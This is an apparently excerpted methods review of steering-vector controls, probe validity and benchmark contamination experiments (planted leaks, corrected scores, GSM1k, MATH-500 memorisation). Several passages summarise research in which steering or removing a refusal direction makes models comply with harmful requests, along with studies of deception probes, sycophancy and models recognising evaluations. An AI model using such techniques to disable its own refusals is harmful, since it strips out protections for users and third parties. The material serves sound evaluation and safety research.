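Adding almost any large vector to a model's activations can change what the model writes. Adding a random vector of equal length at the same layer and tokens shows how much of a steering vector's effect comes from its size alone. Billa found that models amplify small random changes to the activations more at some layers than at others, so a random vector at layer 5 is not a valid control for a steering vector at layer 20. In Gemma-2-2B, the layers that amplified random changes most were usually the ones where steering worked least, though both measures also tend to change with depth.

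Li and Kasneci measured how often one automated attack got Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests. Adding their steering vectors at a strength of 1.5 raised this rate by 29.9 percentage points on average, but subtracting the vectors at the same strength also raised it, by 23.6 points. If the vectors only reduced refusal, subtracting them should have lowered the rate. General disruption of the model could explain both increases, and steering with random vectors of equal length would test that explanation.

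The number of answers the team must generate for the random vectors depends on how it chose the layer and strength. If it searched on the test prompts, it must repeat that search for each random vector. With 20 random vectors, 224 combinations of layer and strength, and 80 test prompts, that would take 20 × 224 × 80 = 358,400 answers. If it chose the layer and strength on other data, it only has to run each random vector through the test prompts once, for 1,600 answers in total.

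A shuffled-pair vector, built by reversing some of the pair differences as in the tests of meaningless probes, is usually harder to beat. Random reversals can preserve part of the real vector, but reversing exactly half of the pairs cancels whatever all the pairs share. The resulting vector will be much shorter than the real one, so the team must rescale it to the same length. To check for the answer-letter problem, the team can also build a vector from all the prompts ending in A minus all those ending in B. If this letter vector moves the test score as much as the honesty vector does, the score is weak evidence about honesty.

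Comparing steering with prompting helps show whether steering is worth the trouble. On AxBench, asking the model to include the concept worked better than every steering method tested. Donnelly and colleagues found that, on one set of harmful requests, their trained model printed its symbol in 5.0% of answers, but in 94.3% when the system prompt added that the conversation was an evaluation. Neither result shows whether a vector represents the named concept, since prompting and steering could both work well.

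Steering results measured on free text can differ from those measured on multiple-choice or yes/no questions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* measures steering with both its yes/no question and a judge's score from 1 to 10. It scales the yes/no result so that 0 means no effect and 1 means steering closed the whole gap between transcripts without the behaviour and transcripts with it. A vector for high-stakes situations scored 1.34 on this scale for real conversations at the highest strength, but the judge's score for the model's own writing rose only from 1.67 to 2.38.

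A vector for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) had the opposite pattern on arithmetic questions. It scored −0.92 on the yes/no question, while the judge's sycophancy score for the model's answers rose from about 1 to 9.42. The vector may have made the model treat the false claims as true, in which case it would not classify agreeing with them as sycophantic. But the judge's score for coherence was only 4.17, so poor writing may also have affected the results.

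Tests on unrelated tasks show what else a vector changes. When Siu and colleagues steered models to make fewer false statements, their political answers moved by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, so a team that checked only reasoning would have missed the shift. Billa compares the gain on the target word with the change in predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. This comparison takes little compute and can be used to choose between layers with similar effects.

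### Whether steering settles what probing cannot

Contrary to what researchers often say, steering only partly resolves the main doubt about probes, which is whether the model uses the information they read. A vector that changes behaviour more than random vectors of equal length must have some specific influence on the output. But the experiment doesn't identify what the direction represents, and the model may never use that direction in the same way without steering.

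Different vectors can also have similar effects. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well on average, so their success at steering didn't identify any one of them as the model's own representation.

One steering vector can also affect several behaviours. Li and Kasneci used optimisation to find a direction in each of their vectors that weakened refusal, then removed it. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance averaged 1.5% without steering, 12.5% with the original vectors and 2.3% with the edited ones. On average, the edited vectors affected the intended behaviours at least as much as the originals did. The original "power-seeking" vector had therefore also been weakening refusal, which its main effect didn't require.

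The sign that works best for a steering vector can conflict with the vector's name. The search by Siu and colleagues allows negative strengths. For agreement with toxic statements, vectors built by the same method worked best at +2 in Qwen-2.5-7B and at −3 in Llama-3.1-8B. If the vectors represented the same attitude in both models, the same sign should have reduced bias in both. One of these choices may be luck, since the search used only 180 validation items, but a team that reported only the improved score would not notice the conflict.

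The best-known steering result, the removal of refusal, also has more than one interpretation. Siu and colleagues build one of their vectors from harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and removing that direction from the activations makes models comply with most harmful requests. The direction could represent refusal or the harmfulness of the request, since a model that no longer recognised harm would comply just as readily as one that could no longer refuse. Asking the steered model whether each request is harmful would help distinguish these interpretations.

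A direction can also be good for probing and poor for steering. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, two probes for deception both reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out data of the same kind. When used for steering at the highest strength, one direction scored 1.53 on the yes/no measure and the other 0.13. By contrast, the direction that Donnelly and colleagues found best for steering was among ten linear probes, none of which consistently beat chance at detecting when their model had recognised a test. The success or failure of a steering experiment therefore doesn't establish whether a probe is valid.

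More specific predictions can narrow down what a vector represents. In the invented study, the "honesty" vector might only make the model apologetic. In most of the stories the honest answer is an admission, such as telling the buyer about the faulty gearbox, so an apologetic model would score as more honest. The team could add stories in which the gearbox is fine and the honest answer is that nothing is wrong. Steering with an honesty vector should leave those answers unchanged, while a vector that only makes the model apologetic would lead it to confess to faults that don't exist.

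## Experiments that put test items into training data

Researchers can re-split their own prompts, but they usually can't see what a developer used to train the language model. Comparing the model's scores on leaked and unleaked test items doesn't isolate the effect of the leak, because the leaked items may also be easier or better known. In a planted-contamination experiment, researchers add test items of their choice to the training data and compare the resulting model with an otherwise identical one that never saw them. Because the added items are the only systematic difference between the two models, this design gives the clearest estimate of how much a leak raises a score.

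Suppose a share c of the test items leaked. The model would get a share a of all items right without the leak, and it gets a share m of the leaked items right with it. If the leaked items are no easier than the rest,

score = (1 − c)·a + c·m = a + c(m − a)

Suppose a model answers 60% of test items correctly without a leak. If 20% of the items leak into its training data and it answers 95% of those correctly, its score rises to 67%. The same leak would raise a stronger model from 90% to only 91%, so it also narrows the gap between weak and strong models. Experiments that plant test items in training data mostly measure accuracy on the leaked items, which can be anywhere from the model's accuracy without the leak to nearly 100%.

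### Memorised labels and rephrased questions

A model may memorise a leaked answer without using it in the test. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured the two separately. They trained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with sentences labelled by sentiment, including half the test items, and then fine-tuned it on the task as usual. They measured memorisation before fine-tuning, by how much more often the model filled in the label correctly for seen test items than for unseen ones. They measured exploitation after fine-tuning, by the difference in test accuracy between seen and unseen items.

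With 200 copies of the labelled data in 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorisation was still 15 points, but exploitation was below 1 point. Showing that a model remembers a test item therefore does not establish that its score is too high.

Developers who try to remove test items from their training data usually search for long runs of matching words. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite test items until a word-overlap filter no longer caught them. They then fine-tuned other models on the rewrites and tested those models on the original items. The scores of models with 13 billion parameters rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, and from 36.0% to 81.1%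 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU items raised the MMLU score to 80.9%.

These comparisons aren't quite fair. The MMLU and GSM8K prompts included five worked examples for the original models and none for the fine-tuned ones. The experiment also had no control model fine-tuned on similar questions from outside the test, so part of each gain may come from practice with the format. But practice is unlikely to explain a rise of 67 points, and the experiment shows that a clean result from a word-overlap filter doesn't rule out contamination.

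### Three recent experiments

More recent experiments use larger models, more copies of the test items or stricter comparisons. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) planted translations in the training data. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) planted competition problems from the MATH benchmark with their solutions. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) planted the answers to artificial coding tasks. BLEU, the measure in the first row, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its words match a reference translation.

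| Experiment | Model sizes (parameters) | Copies of each item | When the items went in | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocyigit and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion | 1, 10 or 100 | 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through pretraining, or spread between 30% and 90% | Up to about 9 BLEU points (1 billion) and 30 (8 billion) |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34 to 344 million | 0 to 3,162 | Throughout pretraining | Almost none up to 10 copies, then a jump to near the maximum at about 100 |
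| Singh | 7 and 31 billion | 32, in each of two formats | Fine-tuning after pretraining | 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points |

A planted experiment needs a clean model for comparison. Kocyigit and colleagues first searched their training data for the test items and found about 10% of them already there, so they dropped those items from the test. They also allowed for the possibility that the planted translations were good practice and made the models better translators. To separate the two effects, they tested every model on the following year's translations as well, which had not leaked:

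inflation = gain on the leaked test − gain on the clean test

Putting both the original test sentences and their translations into the training data inflated scores by up to 26 BLEU points on average.

Singh's design controls for both task difficulty and the general effect of fine-tuning. Each task shows a meaningless key and four possible values, and only a private record gives the correct value. Without the record, the model can only guess, so it scores about 25%. Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an unchanged model, each on the records for a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore has one score from an adapter trained on its record and one from an adapter that wasn't, and the effect is the average difference between these scores.

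| Model | Tasks | Without the record | With the record | Difference (95% interval) | Adapter scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7 to 8.7) | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9 to 11.5) | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0 to 5.6) | 0.28 |

Exposure almost certainly raised the scores in this experiment, but the sizes of the effects are hard to interpret. Singh multiplied each adapter's contribution by a factor of between 0.28 and 0.44, and the two largest effects occurred with the two largest factors. He attributes the variation in effect size to real differences between combinations of model and benchmark, but it could come largely from the differences in this factor. He also trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks in each combination,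 so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

### Repetition and model size

More copies generally raise the score, but no fixed number of copies is a safe limit. The jump at 100 copies in the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues comes from very small models trained on little text. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, and one copy of the MATH test is about 1.4 million tokens. The 100 copies therefore made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 21% of the smallest's, larger shares than a benchmark would have in any ordinary web collection.

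Larger models need fewer copies of test items to inflate their scores. In the translation experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model's inflation was on average 2.5 times that of the smaller model, and it was more sensitive to even a single copy. The 2.5 figure is rough because a one-point BLEU gain doesn't represent the same improvement at every score level, the difference between the models was smaller on another measure of translation quality, and each model size was trained only once. Still, Schaeffer and colleagues' models showed the same trend, with larger models gaining more from the same number of copies.

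Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that training on a single copy of the test items can help a model more than an infinite amount of compute. They measured each model's loss on the reference solutions, which is lower when the model predicts each next token better. From the models trained without the test items, they estimated that no amount of compute would bring the loss below 3.594. Almost all the models trained on even one copy had a lower loss than that.

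The conclusion relies heavily on extrapolating from five small models to a lower limit of 3.594 on the loss. A loss that high is equivalent to choosing among 36 equally likely tokens at each step, which seems far too uncertain for worked solutions in mathematics. Larger clean models would probably fall below this limit. Adding a single copy of the test to the training data didn't noticeably increase the number of problems the models solved. As with BERT, the models had memorized something about the test that didn't help them answer correctly.

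### Timing and forgetting

A model can forget leaked items if it later trains on other text. In one of Kocyigit and colleagues' runs, with 100 copies of German–English translations, an early leak produced a peak of about 70 BLEU, which shrank to about 40 after roughly 100,000 more training steps. Late leaks peaked lower but had a larger effect at the end of training. Spreading the copies out had the largest final effect and is also the most realistic pattern, because developers normally shuffle their training data.

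Magar and Schwartz found that early leaks inflate scores more than late ones, although Kocyigit and colleagues cite them for the opposite result. Exploitation reached 17 points when the labels came in the first third of training and disappeared when they came in the last third. Part of the reason was the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model and usually falls during training. When Magar and Schwartz kept it constant, late leaks had a larger effect. They also fine-tuned their models before the test, unlike the translation experiment, so both results may be right for their own settings.

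Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh text lowered clean models' loss on the MATH test but raised the loss of heavily contaminated models. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems similarly lowered the test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and raised it for models that had seen more. But on altered problems that none of the models had seen, the same fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were evidently getting better at the task while forgetting the test, so a worse test result after fine-tuning doesn't always mean that the model has become worse at the task.

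### Answers, output length and wording

Leaked test questions inflate scores much less without their answers. In the translation experiment, planting only the original sentences or only their translations had small and inconsistent effects. Planting both as separate texts inflated scores more than planting the translations alone, but less than planting each pair together in the exact format of the test. The model also needs some knowledge of the language to benefit from the leak. When Kocyigit and colleagues planted 100 copies of translations from Wolof, which they had otherwise left out of the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 1.5 to 1.8 BLEU.

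The length of the answer also affects whether a model can reproduce it from memory. A multiple-choice question may require only one memorised letter, while a generated solution requires hundreds of tokens. If the model has a 1% chance of departing from the memorised text at each token, it will reproduce all of a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and all of a 400-token solution about 2% of the time.

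Randomness in generation lowers a contaminated model's accuracy, especially on long solutions. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token. In Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model, with 316 copies of the test items planted in its training data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. At temperature 0, length hardly mattered for the most contaminated models, because their chance of departing from the memorised text fell quickly as the solution went on. None of these experiments planted the same questions in both multiple-choice and open form, so they don't show how much the form alone changes the effect.

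The scoring software can also distort such results. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran the official MATH solutions through a widely used evaluation program, it marked only about 70% of them as correct. They helped its developers fix the error before reporting their scores.

The results on rewording seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues trained models on rephrased items, and the models did well on the originals. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on the originals, and these models solved almost none of the problems when either the wording or the numbers changed. But their models were at least 20 times smaller and could solve almost no competition problems without leaked test items in their training data. A larger model may be able to match a paraphrase to a memorised answer.

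In Singh's experiment, the effect was nearly unchanged when he paraphrased the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and smaller, on average, when he also renamed the fields or columns in the data (2.8 to 5.6 points). He takes this as evidence that exposure can raise scores even after the wording of a test changes. However, the key stayed the same in every version, and it was enough on its own for the model to find the memorised value. An ordinary question has no such key, so the result is weak evidence about rewording in general.

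### Correcting a contaminated model's score

With known values of c and m, a team could solve the mixture formula for the clean accuracy:

a = (score − c·m)/(1 − c)

If a model scores 67% overall and answers 95% of the leaked items correctly, its accuracy on the other items is 64% if 10% of the items leaked, 60% if 20% leaked, and 48% if 40% leaked. Evaluators rarely know what fraction leaked, so some researchers instead change how the model generates its answers, to suppress the memorised ones.

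In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on models they had contaminated themselves. They fine-tuned three models on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and sampled 50 answers to each question. The leak raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 22% to 54%. If the other questions were unaffected, the mixture formula gives an accuracy of about 87% on the leaked ones.

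They tested three existing methods and a new one:

- TED samples many answers and discards those that are too similar to the model's most likely answer.
- LNE-blocking estimates how contaminated each question is from the model's confidence, and blocks likely tokens accordingly.
- Shortcut neuron patching looks for the parts of the network that carry the memorised answers and suppresses them.
- RailCap, their own method, checks whether the last four tokens match part of the model's most likely answer. If they do, it makes the next token of that answer no more likely than the runner-up.

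Earlier papers judged such methods by whether the corrected model's average score matched the clean model's. Hou and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because errors on different questions can cancel out. Let d be the corrected model's chance of solving a particular question minus the clean model's. The usual measure is the absolute value of the average of d. If d is +0.3 for half of the questions and −0.3 for the other half, this measure is 0, even though the corrected model's chance is off by 0.3 on every question. Averaging the absolute values of d instead gives 0.3.

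| Correction (Llama-2-7B) | Gap between averages | Average gap per question | Average gap per question, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.324 | 0.379 | 0.326 |
| TED | 0.286 | 0.354 | 0.325 |
| Shortcut neuron patching | 0.178 | 0.240 | 0.248 |
| LNE-blocking | 0.021 | 0.188 | 0.293 |
| RailCap | 0.079 | 0.163 | 0.191 |
| Failing every question | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.490 |

The last row shows why the table has a third measure. The clean model is weak, so a method that made the model fail every question would look fairly good on the simple per-question average. The grouped measure puts questions with similar clean results together and gives each group equal weight, which makes this failure visible. Even a perfect correction wouldn't score exactly zero, because of sampling noise. Two sets of 50 answers from the same clean model differed by 0.041 per question.

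LNE-blocking nearly matched the clean average because its errors cancelled. It left scores on some questions too high, which added 0.104 to the average, and pushed others too low, which subtracted 0.084. The errors may not cancel elsewhere. A test with fewer leaked items would have less remaining inflation to offset the losses. When Hou and colleagues planted paraphrased questions instead of the originals, LNE-blocking did worse than no correction on all three models by the grouped measure.

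RailCap had the smallest grouped gap for every model and both kinds of leak, but in the table it removes only about two-fifths of the grouped gap. The same people designed RailCap and the measure, so an independent test would be useful. None of the methods comes close to recovering the clean model's results question by question.

### From planted leaks to commercial models

Planted experiments measure the effect of a known leak. They can't show how much contamination a commercial model has, because outsiders rarely know which test items its training data contained, how often they appeared, whether the answers were attached, or how much training followed. The effects in these experiments range from none to an almost perfect score, so there is no typical value of m to apply to other models. Singh likewise doesn't offer his results as an estimate of natural contamination from the web.

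The planted leaks also differ from natural ones in ways that bias the measured effect in both directions. Fine-tuning on test items at the end of training leaves the model little chance to forget them, so it probably exaggerates the effect of a few scattered web pages. But the largest model with planted items in its pretraining data had 8 billion parameters, and larger models may memorise more from each copy. The "clean" model in such an experiment may also have test items in its original training data. Hou and colleagues included Pythia partly because its training data is public, so anyone can check it for test items.

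None of these experiments measures how a leak affects a probe or a steering vector. Singh's design would suit the invented study of deceptive answers. The team could train one adapter on half of its 40 scenario families and a second on the other half, then compare the probe's AUROC on each family with and without exposure. That would show how sensitive the probe is to a leak, but not whether the original model had already been trained on the stories. The team would need other evidence for that, such as a lower score on newly written stories or statistical traces of the old ones in the model's predictions.

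## Old tests compared with newly written ones

Researchers who can't inspect a model's training data can write a new test to the same recipe as the old one and score the same models on both. A model can't have memorised questions that nobody had written when its training ended, and nobody can have tuned it to them. But the new questions may also be harder. For each model,

old score − new score = inflation of the old score + difference in difficulty + chance

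If one model scores lower on the new test, its old score could have been inflated or the new questions could be harder, so researchers compare many models. If all the models drop by about the same amount, the new questions may be harder. Contamination and tuning to the test should affect some models more than others.

### New images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They drew new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling process. Classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test set and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 one.

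The ranking of the models hardly changed between the old and new tests. Newer models had the most opportunity to benefit from tuning to the old images, but the more accurate models, which were mostly newer, lost less accuracy on the new tests. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If progress had come from tuning to the old images, these figures would have been below 1.

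On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and one of the weaker models from 85.6% to 73.1%. Such uneven drops can come from a single change in difficulty. Recht and colleagues suggest a model which, in its simplest form, is

accuracy = Φ(skill − difficulty)

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. Solving for the change in difficulty gives 0.45 for both of these models. A team that compared raw drops might therefore suspect contamination where the new items are just harder.

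It is also hard to make a new test as difficult as the old one. ImageNet includes an image only if enough crowd workers select it as an example of its class. Recht and colleagues built three new tests from the same candidate images, varying only how often workers had selected the images. At an average selection rate of 73%, close to the original test's 71%, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower at 85% and 2.1 points higher at 93%.

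*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that nobody can measure the selection rate exactly, so matching the measured rates may not be enough. Suppose seven of ten workers select an image whose true rate is either 50% or 90%. If four-fifths of the old images have a true rate of 90%, old images with seven votes have an average true rate of 76%. If only half of the new candidates have a true rate of 90%, new images with seven votes average 63%. The new test would be harder even though the votes match.

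Recht and colleagues conclude that harder images are the most likely reason for the drops. They acknowledge that reuse of the old test set could also have inflated every model's score on it by about the same amount, which their comparison can't detect.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of matching difficulty. Kaggle usually splits the test data at random into a public part, used for the scores entrants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. The two parts are equally hard on average, so a consistently higher public score is a sign of overfitting.

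In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls both this result and the stable ImageNet rankings surprising.

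### Whether this reassurance applies to probe studies

Researchers have proposed several reasons why reusing test sets so much did so little harm, but most don't apply to a study with 200 test items and 224 settings.

Machine-learning test sets are usually much larger than 200 items. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) puts the usual size at 10,000 or more. With 10,000 items, the best of 224 independent worthless settings would score 51.4% on average, compared with about 60% with 200 items.

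A reused test set is also harder to overfit when there are many classes, according to theoretical work cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is nearly always wrong, so the scores of random classifiers vary about one-sixteenth as much as they would with two classes, the number most probes have.

Recht and colleagues also repeat Blum and Hardt's suggestion that researchers unintentionally follow something like the Ladder. A team that prints all 224 scores and reports the highest doesn't get the Ladder's protection against overfitting to the test set.

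Only the explanation based on similarity between models partly applies to interpretability research. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes that when models make the same mistakes, one is less likely to outscore the others by chance. Probes at neighbouring layers also tend to make the same mistakes, which is consistent with the small inflation in scores that researchers have measured when they choose only the layer on test data. Similarity gives less protection against inflation when the search also varies the prompts, tokens or attention heads.

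The exceptions on Kaggle are another reason for caution. One competition with a large gap had 209 public and 209 private items, and another had 400 and 100. A third, whose split wasn't random, had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, much like a probe study with many prompts from a few scenario families. But small tests don't always lead to overfitting, since competitions with 50, 180 and 300 public items aren't among the outliers that Roelofs and colleagues list.

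Their most popular competition had 35,247 submissions and almost no gap. The appendix gives the size of its public part as 696 items, but the main text gives 249,344. If the smaller figure is correct, this competition would be strong evidence that small tests can withstand reuse.

### GSM1k and its drops by model family

A language model's training text may include the test, unlike the fixed training set of an ImageNet classifier. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K. Human annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a similar number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded problems where the two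 answers differed. They also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

The two tests seem about equally hard. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. They solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones. Only 14 people took part, so this check could have missed a small difference. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, and found similar scores on both tests. This check is weak because one of the models, GPT-2 XL, solved less than 1% of either test, so its scores could hardly have differed.

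| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop, usual prompt | Drop, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 points | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

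The largest drop in accuracy was 8 points. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 13%, which the latest version of the GSM1k paper no longer supports. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models lost accuracy, but the leading models of 2024 lost little or no accuracy. GPT-4o went from 93.1% on the old test to 92.9% on the new one, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 82.4%.

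Harder problems on the new test can't easily explain this pattern. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B Instruct had similar scores on GSM8K (71.9% and 75.2%), but Claude scored 1.6 points higher on the new test and Llama scored 6.2 points lower.

The drop for any one model is much less certain. Its standard error is about 1.6 points for a model that solves 80% of the problems, and changing the prompt can turn a drop into a gain. DeepSeek-Math gained 3.1 points with the usual prompt and lost 6.4 with a prompt that used different worked examples and another answer format. Its GSM8K score was 76.0% with the second prompt but only 18.7% with the usual one, where the scoring program was probably rejecting many correct answers. The paper describes its p-values as two-tailed, but they are one-tailed and need to be doubled.

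To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score on the newly written test. The rank correlation was 0.36, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in rank. The abstract calls the 0.36 figure r², but the reported p-value of 0.03 fits a correlation of 0.36 better.

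Some of the exceptions suggest other causes. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the test text relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about correct solutions leaked through the reward model used in its training. They also suggest that developers may have trained on similar problems or used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release. The Llemma models assigned the test text high probability but scored almost as well on the new test as on the old one. Their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, which evidently made little difference.

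### Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested memorisation more directly by giving Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models the first 60% of a question and checking whether the models wrote the rest word for word. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and AMC and AIME are American school competitions.

| Test | Questions | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed by Llama 3.1 8B |
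|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. If it were merely good at guessing how mathematics questions continue, it should have completed some of the AIME 2025 questions too. This comparison depends on cutting the questions early. When given 80% of the text, Qwen completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 questions and Llama completed 10%, presumably because the last few words are often easy to guess.

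Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for correct answers, yet random rewards also raised scores on the same test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Wu and colleagues reproduced the gain by rewarding answers at random half the time. Much of the gain only made up for the official chat template, which had lowered the model's accuracy below what it could score without the template.

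Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which Qwen can't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, while random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains. They conclude that contamination caused the gain on MATH-500.

The truncated questions are strong evidence that Qwen memorised much of MATH-500, but the comparison of rewards is less conclusive. Unlike the MATH-500 problems, the generated problems require long decimal calculations instead of algebra or geometry. Wu and colleagues also gave partial credit for close answers to these problems. Either difference could affect how the model responds to random rewards.

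Their explanation of how random rewards can help also allows for causes other than memorisation. The training method limits how far a token's probability can move from its old value, in their example to 20% either way. With random rewards, this creates an upward push once the probability has fallen by more than 20% and a downward push once it has risen by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20% without exceeding 1, so only the upward push affects it. Training therefore strengthens outputs the model already gives a high probability. These could be memorised answers or general habits, such as writing reasoning as code.

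Later work hasn't settled the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to stored answers, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) emphasises the limit on probability changes and the randomness of the model's output. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers used random rewards to train an OLMo-2 model on prompts that paired an instruction to solve a mathematics problem with meaningless strings of tokens. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Random rewards can therefore bring out an existing ability or answer format even when the training prompts contain no real questions. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, but reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025.

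### Dated items and current models

A test with dated items lets researchers repeat the comparison of old and new questions for each new model. They compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training data ends. Because difficulty can change from year to year, they also need a second model with an earlier cutoff. If model A's training data runs to the end of 2024 and model B's ends in 2023, an estimate of A's contamination is

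(A's 2024 score − A's 2025 score) − (B's 2024 score − B's 2025 score)

The change in difficulty cancels if it affects both models equally. If their scores are far apart, converting them with the Φ formula first is better. The estimate is very noisy for a small test. With 30 questions a year and scores near 50%, its standard error could be as high as 18 points. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that constantly updated tests take a lot of work and make progress harder to track.

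Comparisons on current models don't always control for differences in difficulty between the old and new tests. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that the models have overfitted to familiar tasks. That may be right, but the drops are similar enough that harder tasks could explain both. Testing a model with an earlier training cutoff, or human programmers, on both versions would help show whether the modified tasks are harder.

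The paper's evidence from base models (models before chat training) is more direct. After answering one test question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test questions that weren't in its prompt. Over many runs, it reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test questions with their answers. When the researchers counted all of these questions as wrong, its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%.

The new score greatly underestimates the model's ability, since the model could probably have solved many of the leaked problems anyway. The same figures imply that it solved about 92% of the leaked problems and 87% of the others. If the others were clean and equally hard, the leak would have raised the overall score by only about 5 points. The effect could be larger if some of the others had also leaked undetected.

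### Telling the causes apart

Four different causes can make a score fall on a new test, and each calls for a different extra measurement.

| Cause | Who loses accuracy | Measurement that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Models trained on the old items | Complete truncated questions; test a model with an earlier cutoff |
| Adaptive reuse | Models or settings chosen by their old scores | Score both chosen and unchosen settings on a random part of the old data that nobody has used |
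| Different difficulty | Nearly all models, and often people | Measure human solve rates on both tests |
| Sensitivity to wording | Models that depend on particular phrasing | Reword both the old and the new items |

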